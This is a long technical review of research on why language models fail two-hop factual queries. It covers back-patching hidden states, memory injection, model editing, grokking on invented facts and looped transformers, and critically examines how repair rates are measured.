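*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches hidden states taken from a model's written reasoning and distinguishes recoverability from success density. Recoverability is the share of examples that the model answers correctly under at least one patch. Success density is the share of all patches on an example that produce a correct answer. The table above gives only recoverability. Two models could have the same recoverability even if 200 pairs repair each repairable query in one and a single pair does in the other, though the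 first would be much easier to fix in practice.

### Queries that were already correct

Biran and colleagues also back-patched the queries that the models had answered correctly, and report 100% success at both tokens. This does not show that the intervention is harmless, because under the any-pair measure a query passes if just one of its patches leaves the answer intact.

Some patches hardly change anything. The states after layers 30 and 31 differ only by what one layer adds, so copying one over the other is a small change. At t1, that change can affect the answer only through attention from "is" to "Imagine" in the last layer or two, where little information usually moves. A score of 100% is therefore close to guaranteed, and it would still be 100% if most of the other 495 patches made the model answer incorrectly.

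A better check would choose the patch in advance and then count how many correct answers it breaks. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) ran a similar check on models that take both speech and text. It applied back-patching to inputs in which the speech and text agreed, and found no noticeable disruption. A method for two-hop queries would need the same test, because there is no way to tell which answers need repair when a model is in use.

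### Where the successful patches lie

To show which layers matter, Biran and colleagues drew heat maps with the source layer on one axis and the destination layer on the other. Each cell shows the share of all successful patches that used that pair of layers. For LLaMA 2 13B, the maps for t1 and t2 look quite different.

At t1, successes concentrate where the source layer is low, and there are none where the destination is high. Biran and colleagues connect the low sources with the first hop, which the model resolves at t1 in its lower layers. Patching there runs those layers again, which can help the model get from "the performer of Imagine" to Lennon. On this reading, the first hop failed, either because the model had not finished it or because it finished a few layers too late for the computation at "is" to use the result. A high destination can't help with either problem, because too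 few layers remain to complete the computation.

The low source layers also suggest that a state from near the top of the network is a poor substitute at t1. The top layers prepare to predict the next word, which after "Imagine" is "is", so a very late state may have lost much of its information about the song or its performer.

At t2, back-patching succeeds mostly when the source layer is high and the destination layer is low. The answer normally becomes readable in the high layers at t2, so this pattern suggests that back-patching there helps with the second hop. The late state presumably contains Lennon and "spouse", and returning it to a lower layer gives the model more layers to process it and access to facts that the upper layers may lack. This is the pattern that the late-resolution account predicts most directly. Liu and colleagues interpret it slightly differently, suggesting that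 the later state compensates for weak recall in the shallow layers by making the model more likely to recall the answer at all.

The maps' percentages are shares of successful patches, so the queries that are easiest to repair presumably have the most influence on them. A query repaired by 100 different pairs would contribute 100 successes, compared with one for a query repaired by a single pair. The maps also don't show how often each pair succeeds, so even the pair with the brightest cell could fail on most queries.

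Pythia 6.9B has the highest repair rate at t1, yet its bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than in successes. This is a further objection to reading the t1 map as evidence that the patches correct a late first hop. If they did, we might expect them to help most in the models where the bridge entity arrives latest in failures. The objection is weak because models differ in many other ways.

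### Why LLaMA models gain more at t2

All four LLaMA models have a higher repair rate at t2 than at t1. Biran and colleagues suggest that the computation may fail more often in the stages at the last token. In the running example, the model would have found Lennon at "Imagine" but failed to get from him to Ono at "is".

The difference between patching t2 and patching t1 varies a lot across models. In LLaMA 3 8B, patching t2 repaired 31 more queries out of 371 than patching t1. In LLaMA 2 13B the difference was 15 out of 413. In the other two it was 5 out of 351 and 3 out of 595, which is too small to mean much. Pythia 6.9B reached its 66.33% at t1, so patching t2 does not work better in every model.

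Even where the difference is substantial, patching could work better at t2 without failures being more common there. A patch at t1 affects the answer only through attention, so it has to take effect before attention finishes carrying information from "Imagine" to "is", whereas a patch at t2 directly changes the vector that the model turns into its prediction. The late state at t2 may also contain the answer already, as the Patchscopes readings of failed queries suggest. In that case, the patch may give the model more layers in which to rank Ono above a wrong name, without any new lookup.

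### The same method on another kind of error

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, used back-patching on errors that don't involve two-hop facts. They gave models a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", mixed in unrelated sentences as distractors, and asked both whether the bank was a geographical feature and whether it was a financial institution. They counted an item as correct only if the model got both questions right, so guessing would succeed on 25% of items.

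Their explanation for the errors resembles the late-resolution account. The question tokens take information from "bank" mainly in the middle layers. If the model resolves "bank" to mean a riverbank only after those layers, the information they take doesn't include the resolved meaning. The researchers therefore copied later states of "bank" into earlier layers. As in *Hopping Too Late*, they counted an item as repaired if any layer pair worked.

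Back-patching raised Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on ambiguous-word items by more than 30 percentage points, from a baseline of 50% set by the choice of distractors. It also helped when the cue gave a country a new capital or revealed someone's gender. Results were very similar for Llama-2 13B on all three kinds of item and for Gemma-2 2B on ambiguous words.

*Racing Thoughts* also includes three comparisons that help in interpreting back-patching.

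A search over many patches could succeed just by disturbing the model often enough, especially when the only answers are "yes" and "no". To test this, Lepori and colleagues added random noise to the state of "bank" instead, making 20 attempts at each layer they tested and again counting any success. Accuracy rose very modestly, far less than with back-patching, so the gains from back-patching on these items depend on what the patched state contains.

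In a second version of back-patching, Lepori and colleagues put the later state into every layer from the destination up to the source, so that those layers could not process it further. This worked about as well as the ordinary version, except for patches into layers 2 and 4, where the ordinary version worked better. They conclude that the benefit comes from having the resolved word available earlier rather than from the extra computation.

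For two-hop queries, a frozen patch could separate these explanations at t1, where having Lennon available sooner might be enough to help. At t2, a frozen patch could not correct the first word of the answer. No earlier token reads from "is", so freezing its layer 20 state from layer 6 to layer 20 gives layer 21 the same input as in the original run. Any correction of that word at t2 must therefore come from layers processing the state again.

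Lepori and colleagues also tested each layer pair in Gemma-2 9B on all the ambiguous-word items. Many pairs gave modest gains, but none came close to the 30-point gain from choosing the best pair for each item. Copying late states into the earliest layers often reduced accuracy. The 30-point figure therefore considerably overstates what any one fixed patch could do on that task, and there is no obvious reason to expect two-hop queries to be different.

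### Choosing the layers in advance

Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve answers, because they have no rule for choosing the layers beforehand and only some patches work. Lepori and colleagues state the same limit for their own interventions and add that a user would need to know which word to patch.

Biran and colleagues also tested only two-hop queries. They expect the method to extend to longer chains but leave testing this to later work. Longer chains may now be easier to study than in 2024, since *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that newer models can answer some three-hop questions without written steps.

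Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought to be far more effective than back-patching for anyone who only wants correct answers. Results from Yu and colleagues in *Composition Collapse* support this. Chain of thought recovered 70 to 75% of failures, more than back-patching did in any reported case, and it required no search for the right layers, although the models and questions were different.

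In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to turn back-patching into a usable method for two-hop questions by training a classifier to choose which tokens to patch. They used LLaMA 2 7B and always copied states from layer 15 into layer 8. To create training data, they patched each token on its own in 1,024 questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop question dataset, and checked whether the patch led to the correct answer. They trained the classifier on the resulting 24,912 examples to decide from a token's hidden state whether to patch it.

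| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, unmodified | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patching | 23.63% (± 0.7, three runs) |
| Chain of thought | 27.44% |

The gain of about five percentage points is more than half of what chain of thought adds. It is also a more useful measure than a repair rate, because it comes from one patched run per question rather than a search through hundreds of outputs for a correct one, and any right answers that the patch breaks count against it. The gain isn't comparable with the 41 to 42% that Biran and colleagues report for the same model, because they tested only queries that the model had failed despite knowing both facts. Jan and colleagues included questions that the model could already answer and did not check whether it knew the separate facts.

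The classifier selected almost every token for patching, so it contributed less than the design suggests. Each question had only one or two exceptions, mostly the symbol that marks the start of the text, a symbol for unknown tokens, or a full stop. Auto-Patching is therefore close to a fixed rule of running the sentence up to layer 15, then sending nearly all of it through layers 9 to 15 again. A looped model does something similar by design. The paper also describes the 1,024 questions as both the source of the training examples and the test, so some of the gain could come from testing on familiar questions. A rule that patches nearly everything can benefit little from that familiarity, but a test on separate questions would have settled whether it did.

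Jan and colleagues tested the choice of layers in two smaller experiments on 128 questions. They first kept the source five layers above the destination and moved both up the network. Accuracy peaked with sources around layers 10 to 12 and then fell. They suggest that earlier states are still incorporating information from the sentence, while later ones have become too specialised in predicting the next word. They then widened the gap, starting with source layer 16 and destination layer 14, then 17 and 13, and so on. Accuracy improved at first and declined slightly once the gap became large. The best layers for this model therefore seem to be in the lower middle of the network, a moderate distance apart, but these results are averages over questions and don't show how to choose layers for a particular question.

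Layer pairs may also transfer poorly between datasets. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) applied pairs that had worked in an earlier study of speech-and-text models to a rebuilt version of the same task with newly synthesised audio. The patches changed 26 of 300 outcomes, 14 for the better and 12 for the worse. The paper attributes the missing gain to sensitivity to the exact configuration and does not treat it as refuting the earlier result. Repeating the patch does not make up for a poor choice of layers either, at least for image tokens. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task.

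## What a repaired answer shows

Biran and colleagues infer from the success of back-patching that "the later layers indeed sometimes lack the needed functionality". A late state leads to the wrong answer when it continues up the network, but to the right one when it is patched into a lower layer. The lower layers therefore seem to have something that the upper ones lack, presumably the second fact, though this last inference is the weak step in the argument.

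Take a repair at t2. Let $F_a(x)$ be the model's answer when the vector at "is" equals $x$ after layer $a$ and layers $a+1$ to $L$ then process it, with the earlier tokens left as they were. A repair from source layer $s$ to destination layer $d$ means that

$$F_s(x^s) \neq \text{Ono}, \qquad F_d(x^s) = \text{Ono}$$

Both computations start from the same vector and finish with the same layers, $s+1$ to $L$. In the second, layers $d+1$ to $s$ process the vector first, so those layers must account for the different result. They may look up Lennon's spouse, but they may also strengthen a weak trace of Lennon or lower the rank of a wrong name. The first computation shows only that the upper layers failed to get Ono from this one vector. They may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it from a poor input.

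Biran and colleagues allow for some of this in the body of their paper, where they suggest that the model may run out of layers, may pass information on before fully resolving it, or may have only the upper layers left for recall. Back-patching could help in all three cases, but only the last is about where the model stores facts.

### Knowledge in the lower layers

If the lower layers hold a fact that the upper ones lack, it should matter which layers process the state again, and not just how many. The heat map for t2 can't be used to separate these two effects. Most successful patches there go from a high layer to a low one, which seems to fit, but a lower destination changes both which layers process the state again and how many. A patch from layer 28 to layer 5 adds 23 layers, while one from layer 28 to layer 20 adds only 8.

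A cleaner test would keep the state and the number of extra layers fixed and vary only which layers are repeated. One run would pass the layer 20 state at "is" through layers 6 to 10 and then continue from layer 21. A second run would pass the same state through layers 16 to 20 before continuing from layer 21. If Ono appears only in the first run, the lower layers contributed something that the higher ones could not. Biran and colleagues did not make this comparison. Jan and colleagues came close when they moved the source and destination up the network together, always five layers apart, and accuracy eventually fell. The number of extra layers can't explain the fall, because it stayed the same. However, the patched state also changed, and a very late state may be a poor input at any layer.

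Even a clear result would leave open what "knowledge in the lower layers" means. The repeated layers include attention sublayers, which let "is" read from "Imagine" again. The missing fact could therefore come from the weights of the lower MLP sublayers or from attributes already in the vector at "Imagine". Blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" only in the repeated layers would help distinguish these sources. Biran and colleagues report such blocking only for unpatched runs.

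### Extra layers of any kind

If the late state at "is" already contains Ono, the repeated layers only have to rank her higher. In that case, repeating upper layers should work about as well as repeating lower ones, and most repairs should occur in queries whose late state already contained the answer.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes decoded the right answer at t2 in 40% of failed queries, and back-patching at t2 repaired 47%. Biran and colleagues don't say how much the two groups overlap. Vocabulary projection would test this better than Patchscopes because it adds almost no processing. If "Ono" already ranks among the top few words in the projected state, the patch may only have had to raise its rank.

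A repaired answer does not always point to a missing fact. Back-patching also worked in Lepori and colleagues' experiments with ambiguous words, where the models presumably knew both meanings of "bank".

### Luck across hundreds of attempts

The any-pair measure also leaves room for luck. If each of $n$ pairs had the same independent chance $p$ of producing the right answer, the chance of at least one success would be

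$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives some values. The columns for 496 and 3,160 pairs correspond to models with 32 and 80 layers.

| Chance per pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 496 pairs | 3,160 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 27.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.1% | 95.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | about 100% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the pairs are not independent. By the formula, a chance of about 1 in 900 per pair would reproduce LLaMA 2 7B's repair rate at t2, and about 1 in 3,700 would reproduce LLaMA 3 70B's. If neighbouring pairs behave so similarly that 496 of them amount to only 50 independent attempts, the required chance for LLaMA 2 7B rises to about 1 in 90.

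Whether luck could produce repair rates this high depends on the question. A disturbed model that answers at random may well say the United States when asked for a country, but it will hardly ever say Yoko Ono when asked for somebody's spouse. The same repair rate would therefore be more impressive for spouses than for nationalities.

The obvious control is to patch in random vectors, or states from unrelated queries, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for success. Biran and colleagues report no such control. Lepori and colleagues ran one with random noise on their yes-or-no questions, and the noise helped very little. There is also a random-patch control for models that process images.

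A related experiment on arithmetic shows how large the effect of a random patch can be. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* used 1,319 school-level word problems. The researchers had a model write out its solutions and recorded the hidden state of every written token at every second layer. They then patched these states, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that asked for the answer alone. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems under that prompt without a patch, but for 99.5% of the problems at least one patch gave the right answer. A single patch succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer.

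The researchers then replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same magnitude, and 20.7% of those patches still produced the right answer. So most of the effect depended on what the state contained, but about a fifth of it did not. Under the any-patch rule, random vectors would recover an even larger share of problems, because one working patch is enough for a problem to count as recovered. If a problem has dozens of successful patches and a fifth of them still work with random vectors, it probably still counts.

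Random vectors may have done so well because the prompt told the model not to show its steps. When a patch led the model to write a full solution anyway, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only an answer. A random vector may sometimes stop the model from answering directly, an effect that would be less likely to matter for a two-hop query written as an unfinished sentence ending in "is".

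The arithmetic experiment also suggests a better measure than the share of queries that at least one patch repairs. The researchers found the patch location that recovered the most problems, then repeatedly added the one that recovered the most of those remaining. When the model could write at length, the best single location among the early tokens of the written solution recovered 71 to 80% of problems, while no location among later tokens recovered more than 24%. If the same method showed that three or four layer pairs accounted for most repairs of two-hop queries, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but it would be hard to exclude if hundreds were needed.

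Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jan and colleagues' nearly fixed patch raised accuracy with only one patched run per question.

### Another attempt at the first hop

The model may also fail before it resolves Lennon, as Biran and colleagues suggest for some repairs at t1. A patch that only completes the first hop doesn't show whether the upper layers hold the second fact.

One check would be to see whether the bridge entity appears in the patched run where it was missing before. A more direct test is to supply the bridge entity, Lennon, at different layers. If supplying it at layer 20 yields Ono, layers 21 and above can do the second hop, and the original problem was getting to Lennon. If it must be supplied by layer 8, the problem is that the model resolves Lennon too late. Nobody has reported this test on the queries that back-patching repaired, but three earlier interventions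 resemble it in different ways.

### Moving the first hop into a separate prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to try a repair that doesn't require knowing the bridge entity. One of their queries was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", where the bridge entity is Microsoft. They ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" on its own and recorded the hidden state of its last token. They then replaced the hidden state of the last token of "The current CEO of" with that state and let the model continue.

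This design excludes one of the readings above. The recorded state forms without any information about "CEO", so the model can't have begun to answer the full question at that point. Some attributes of Microsoft may be present, but the layers above the patch have to determine which one is needed to answer the question.

The patch gave the right answer for 23 of the 46 usable queries (50%), compared with 19.57% for ordinary prompting and 35.71% for step-by-step prompting. This comparison favors the patch because a query counted as correct if any combination of source and destination layer worked, which allows 1,600 attempts in a 40-layer model, while each baseline had one. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. It seems to cover a slightly different set of queries, since 35.71% of 46 isn't a whole number.

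The scoring is also generous because it counts the right answer anywhere in the next 20 tokens. If a patch led the model to write the bridge entity, "Microsoft", and then name its chief executive, the query would still count as repaired.

The advantage of patching into layers 6 to 16 fits the idea that an entity has to be represented early for the model to look up facts about it. But the patch also overwrites any information about "CEO" in the vector at "of". A patch into a late layer leaves the model few layers in which to recover the relation, so it could fail even if the late layers held every fact about Microsoft.

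### Supplying the bridge entity

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, added the bridge entity's name directly to the computation. For "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", they took the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", converted them into a vector with the matrix that the model uses to score output words, and added it to the output of one attention sublayer:

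$$a^{\ell} \leftarrow a^{\ell} + \tau\, B\, W_U^{\top}$$

Here $B$ marks which tokens belong to the name, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the injection. They tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 in two GPT-2 models, using 106 handwritten prompts and 1,000 prompts generated from a database. The table gives the average probability of the right next word before injection and its average relative change at the best layer and strength.

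| Model and prompts | Bridge entity named in prompt | Bridge entity not named | Best layer | Change with bridge entity | Change with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 15.7% | 8.7% | 7 of 12 | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 28% | 15.7% | 14 of 36 | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.07% | 0.086% | 6 of 12 | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
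| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.23% | 0.2% | 8 of 36 | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

The success measure is stricter than the one for back-patching because all the prompts in a set share the same layer and strength. Random words, used as a control, did far worse than the right name in every set, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gains.

The often-quoted 424% increase is the least informative figure in the table. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small assigned the right word a probability below 0.1% even when the prompt named the bridge entity, so it mostly lacked the second fact. A fivefold increase from there is still only about half a percent. The handwritten prompts are better evidence. Naming the bridge entity makes a real difference on them, and injection at a middle or lower layer appears to close much of that gap.

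A repaired answer may mean that the model used the injected entity to answer the question, or only that the entity's name made related words more likely. "Great Barrier Reef" is associated with "Australia" whatever the question is. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later tested how injection affects unrelated questions in LLaMA-2-7B. On those questions, it raised the probability of the answer to the original question by 2,672% on average, compared with 221% on the original question itself. The first percentage is inflated because the starting probabilities on unrelated questions were tiny, but part of the effect is clearly unrelated to a second hop.

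Li and colleagues' own method changes the model's weights. They started with two-hop queries that a model got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly. For each query, they ran the second question by itself, such as "The nationality of Edgar Allan Poe is" for a query about the creator of the fictional detective C. Auguste Dupin. They copied the output of one sublayer at a time from this run into the two-hop run. Copying an attention output at the last token raised the probability of the right answer most, and the effect peaked at layers 18 and 19 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B.

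The edit makes this substitution permanent. Let $k_*$ be the input to the attention sublayer's output matrix in the two-hop run, and $v_*$ that matrix's output in the single-fact run. Li and colleagues looked for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies

$$\hat{W}^{\top}k_* = v_*$$

while changing the matrix's behaviour on other text as little as possible. Before the edit, the right answer was more probable than the model's earlier wrong answer in 59.5% of cases. After it, the share was 87.5%. The starting figure is surprisingly high for a set of failures, perhaps because Li and colleagues identified the failures with questions and tested the edit with sentences to complete. On the same measure memory injection reached 63.0%, and the Patchscopes repair reached 53.0%, below the unedited model.

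They interpret the layer 18 and 19 result as showing where the model forms and uses the bridge entity. But Geva and colleagues found that in single-fact prompts, attention in the middle and upper layers also brings the answer to the last token. The copied output may therefore contain "American" as well as Poe. Results on other questions suggest that it contains much of the answer. The edit raised the right answer's probability by 1,700% on the edited query, but by only 127% on queries that shared the first hop and asked for something else, such as the city where Dupin's creator died.

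Their second experiment avoids this problem. When they removed the bridge entity's tokens, as measured by vocabulary projection, from the last token's hidden state at layers 15 to 20, the probability of the right answer fell. Removing random tokens had almost no effect. The model was evidently still using the bridge entity around the middle of the network, although the experiment doesn't show whether it could have used it in later layers.

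Li and colleagues also proposed late resolution as a cause of some failures, a few months before *Hopping Too Late*. They sorted errors in 200 two-hop examples by type. In 36% the model answered with the bridge entity, in 15% the bridge entity seemed to have been lost, in 12% the model took a shortcut from the first entity, and in 14% it gave a near miss, such as Los Angeles for the capital of the United States. They then used vocabulary projection to plot the bridge entity across layers in one example of each type. It appeared too late only in the near miss, at the last layer. In the other three it was weak or never appeared. Vocabulary projection tends to detect entities late, and one example doesn't show that all the near misses were late. Still, the plots suggest that late resolution is one kind of failure among several.

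### What the repairs support

Sakarvadia and colleagues inject the bridge entity's name, and Li and colleagues write a question about the entity, so both need to know what it is. In effect they do the first hop for the model. An improved answer suggests that the model can make some use of Lennon if he is represented in the right place. It can't show that the model had identified Lennon in the original run, whether early or late.

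The Patchscopes repair doesn't need the bridge entity, but someone has to split the query by hand, and the model then processes the first part without the second relation before it. The model may resolve "the performer of Imagine" more easily alone than within the full query. Back-patching at t2 needs neither the entity nor the split. Every vector in the patched run comes from the same query and the same weights, so the patch doesn't supply missing information.

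Back-patching gives the best evidence that the model already has the information it needs, even though its measure of success is the loosest. It doesn't show that the later layers lacked the second fact, since extra processing or a clearer first hop could produce the same repair. Without a random-patch control on two-hop queries, it is also uncertain how many repairs are luck. Still, the repairs support a more modest claim, that in many failed queries the needed information is present and the same weights can use it when processing starts from a different depth.

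## Whether later layers can still use the second fact

Several experiments test without back-patching whether the upper layers can retrieve the second fact. The most controlled ones use small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts, so the researchers know every fact in the training data and whether it ever appeared there as a second hop.

### Small models trained on invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model on a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 40,000 facts, 20 per entity. A two-hop query gives the first entity and the two relations, and the model must complete it with the final entity. With real entities, the query "Imagine, performer, spouse" would have the answer "Yoko Ono".

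They divided the facts at random. They used 95% of them, the chained facts, to build two-hop examples for the training data. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appear in training only on their own.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop queries built from chained facts, but after roughly 50 times as much training it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On queries built from isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, although the model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly.

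Wang and colleagues located each hop by combining vocabulary projection with a form of patching, in which they changed one input token, put a hidden state from the changed run into the normal run, and counted how often the prediction changed. In the fully trained model, the two hops divide at layer 5. The lower layers find the bridge entity and place it at the first relation's token, while the vector at the second relation's token keeps that relation. The upper layers then combine the two to produce the answer. This model does the hops strictly in sequence, as the first claim of the late-resolution account requires.

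Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on isolated facts to what training favours. Suppose the training data has 7.2 two-hop examples for each chained fact, one of the ratios they used. A model that memorises everything must store 273,600 two-hop examples as well as the 40,000 facts. A model that composes facts can keep the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy of up to 38,000 chained facts in its upper layers, which is about a quarter as much. Training favours the second solution in the long run, partly because of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. But copying the 2,000 isolated facts into the upper layers wouldn't help with any training example, so training doesn't lead the model to do it.

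Wang and colleagues confirmed that this model's layer 5 states contain the bridge entity and the second relation for isolated queries as well as chained ones. The third claim therefore holds for these failures, but the second claim, that the bridge entity is resolved later when a query fails, does not.

Results from a second task support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, which also requires two facts. The model learned to look up both values in parallel in its lower layers, and it generalised to isolated facts. Evidently, the model can use an isolated fact when its lower layers can retrieve it.

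However, isolated facts also differ from chained ones in that they never occur in any two-hop example. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) separates the two differences. For some facts, the researchers removed the two-hop training examples that used them as the second hop. The model then consistently failed test queries that needed those facts as the second hop, but its performance on other queries didn't change, even when they used the same facts as the first hop. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the earlier the model learned to use it that way.

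If two-hop answers fail because the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, giving those layers the same weights as the lower ones should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers share the weights of the first four. The model began to answer queries built from isolated facts, though it learned them much more slowly than queries built from chained facts. Each token still passes through eight layers, so extra depth can't explain the improvement, as it might in back-patching.

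### What the upper layers learn from single facts

Wang and colleagues used isolated facts for both hops of their hardest queries. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* varies each hop separately, using another eight-layer model with the same numbers of entities, relations and facts. The first two letters of a test set's name describe the first and second hops in order, with I for a chained fact and O for an isolated one.

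| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | chained | chained | about 100% |
| Test-OI | isolated | chained | over 80% |
| Test-IO | chained | isolated | almost 0% |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% |

A query is harder to learn when its first fact is isolated and practically impossible to learn when its second fact is isolated, even after 3.5 million training steps.

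The researchers then tested whether the first hop produces a usable bridge entity. They took a two-hop query from the training data and replaced the bridge entity's layer 5 state with a state for the same entity from a single-fact prompt. In the running example, they would take the state for Lennon from a prompt about another song and put it into the query about Imagine. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a query with a different answer, so the model had to use the patched entity to succeed.

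Early in training these patches mostly failed, because the model represented the same entity differently in different contexts. Patches from chained facts started to work first, at about the time accuracy on Test-II rose, and patches from isolated facts started to work later, when accuracy on Test-OI rose. By the end of training, the upper layers could use the bridge entity's state even when the first fact was isolated, provided the second fact was chained. Replacing the patched state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model does rely on that state.

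The bridge entity is therefore in place, so the failures on Test-IO and Test-OO must arise in the second hop. The researchers propose that the upper layers learn the wrong operation from single facts. When the model trains on "John Lennon, spouse", the lower layers have already found Yoko Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert the state for Ono into a prediction of her name. They are never trained to start from a state for Lennon and look up his spouse, which the two-hop query requires.

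One test of this idea fits a single matrix $W$ that predicts the final state at the relation's token from the state at a lower layer $\ell$:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

If the upper layers only convert a finished answer into an output, a single matrix should approximate their computation well for all facts. For single facts, the fit was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards. For two-hop queries, the fit at layer 5 was clearly worse, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

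In a second test, the researchers blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For a single fact, they stopped the relation's token from attending to the entity's token. This lowered accuracy considerably when done in the lower layers, but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For a two-hop query, they stopped the second relation's token from attending to the first relation's token, where the bridge entity is. Blocking the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

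The upper layers can do more than convert answers into output, since they look up second facts successfully in Test-II and Test-OI. But they cannot look up particular facts that they never had to use as a second hop during training. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation, which describes the same gap as a missing copy of those facts.

### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

The researchers tried two remedies. The first trains only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. These layers receive the layer 5 states that stand for Lennon and "spouse" in two-hop queries, rather than the tokens for "John Lennon" and "spouse", and learn to output Yoko Ono. After a fully trained model received 7,750 further training steps, accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially from near zero.

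The first remedy uses no two-hop examples, but its inputs closely resemble what the upper layers receive during a two-hop query. It is therefore better evidence of what was missing than of the model having learned to generalise. It shows that the upper layers can retrieve an isolated fact once they have learned it in the right form.

A variant of the experiment shows that the form of the input also matters. The researchers fed the raw token vectors for all the single facts into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers on them, alternating this with normal training. Accuracy on Test-IO rose to nearly 100%, but Test-OO reached only about 4%, and Test-OI fell from over 80% to about 6%. The upper layers could now use the isolated facts as second hops, but the extra training had interfered with using them as first hops.

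The second remedy is a looped model, a transformer that applies the same layers more than once to each token before answering. If $F$ is a block of four layers, the looped model computes

$$F(F(x))$$

where a standard eight-layer model would use two different blocks. Any fact that the block can retrieve on the first pass is also in the weights on the second. This is the same kind of weight sharing that Wang and colleagues tried, and the table gives the researchers' results with two architectures. The invented facts are as before, and the real ones come from Wikidata.

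| Looped model | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Elsewhere, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports lower accuracy for looping with invented facts, about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO. The higher figures may come from a deeper model, since adding layers helped and a looped model with only four layers reached about 10% on Test-OO. Even 60% is far above the standard model's near-zero accuracy.

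Sharing the weights helps only if the second pass receives a state that those weights can process. The researchers compared the bridge entity's layer 5 state in a two-hop query with the layer 1 state produced by the entity's own token. The cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.00 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. Looping apparently made the model represent the bridge entity much as it represents an entity named in the prompt.

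Two features of these experiments limit what they imply about ordinary language models. The first is word order. These queries name the first entity before both relations, so the second lookup can't begin at the token where the bridge entity forms. It might begin there in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where both relations come before the entity.

The training data is also unusually rich in two-hop examples. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that generalisation even to Test-II requires more than about 5.4 such examples per fact, while an existing multi-hop dataset built from Wikipedia has about 0.5. The researchers therefore took their real facts from an unusually dense part of Wikidata. Web text also isn't divided into chained and isolated facts. A phrase like "the singer's wife, Yoko Ono" may train the upper layers to retrieve one marriage, while a less famous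 one appears only in plain statements. If pretrained models learn in the same way, their upper layers should be able to retrieve some facts and not others.

### Supplying the bridge entity at different layers

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) supplied the bridge entity to pretrained models at a chosen layer and checked whether they could still complete the second hop, a test that back-patching cannot provide.

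In the prompt "The head of state of the country of citizenship of", followed by a person's name, the bridge entity is a country, such as Japan. Shi ran the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and recorded the model's hidden state for Japan. He then put that state into the two-hop prompt at the last token of the description, one layer at a time. The prompt still didn't name Japan, but from the layer where he inserted the state, the description had the hidden state of a country the model had just read about.

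The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer. The last column comes from a separate test of how long later tokens keep using the bridge entity.

| Model (layers) | Without the patch | Best with the patch | Layers where it works best | Bridge entity named in the prompt | Layer where reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 6% | 20% | 2–10 | 34% | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 3% | 26% | 0–10 | 33% | 18 |
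| Qwen3-8B (36) | 4% | 20% | 6–12 | 22% | 26 |

Accuracy is low throughout because Shi didn't check beforehand whether the models knew the second fact, and scored only one phrasing of each query. The fair comparison is with naming the bridge entity outright, and at its best the patch achieved 60 to 90% of that accuracy. Above the layers in the table, the benefit shrank towards zero.

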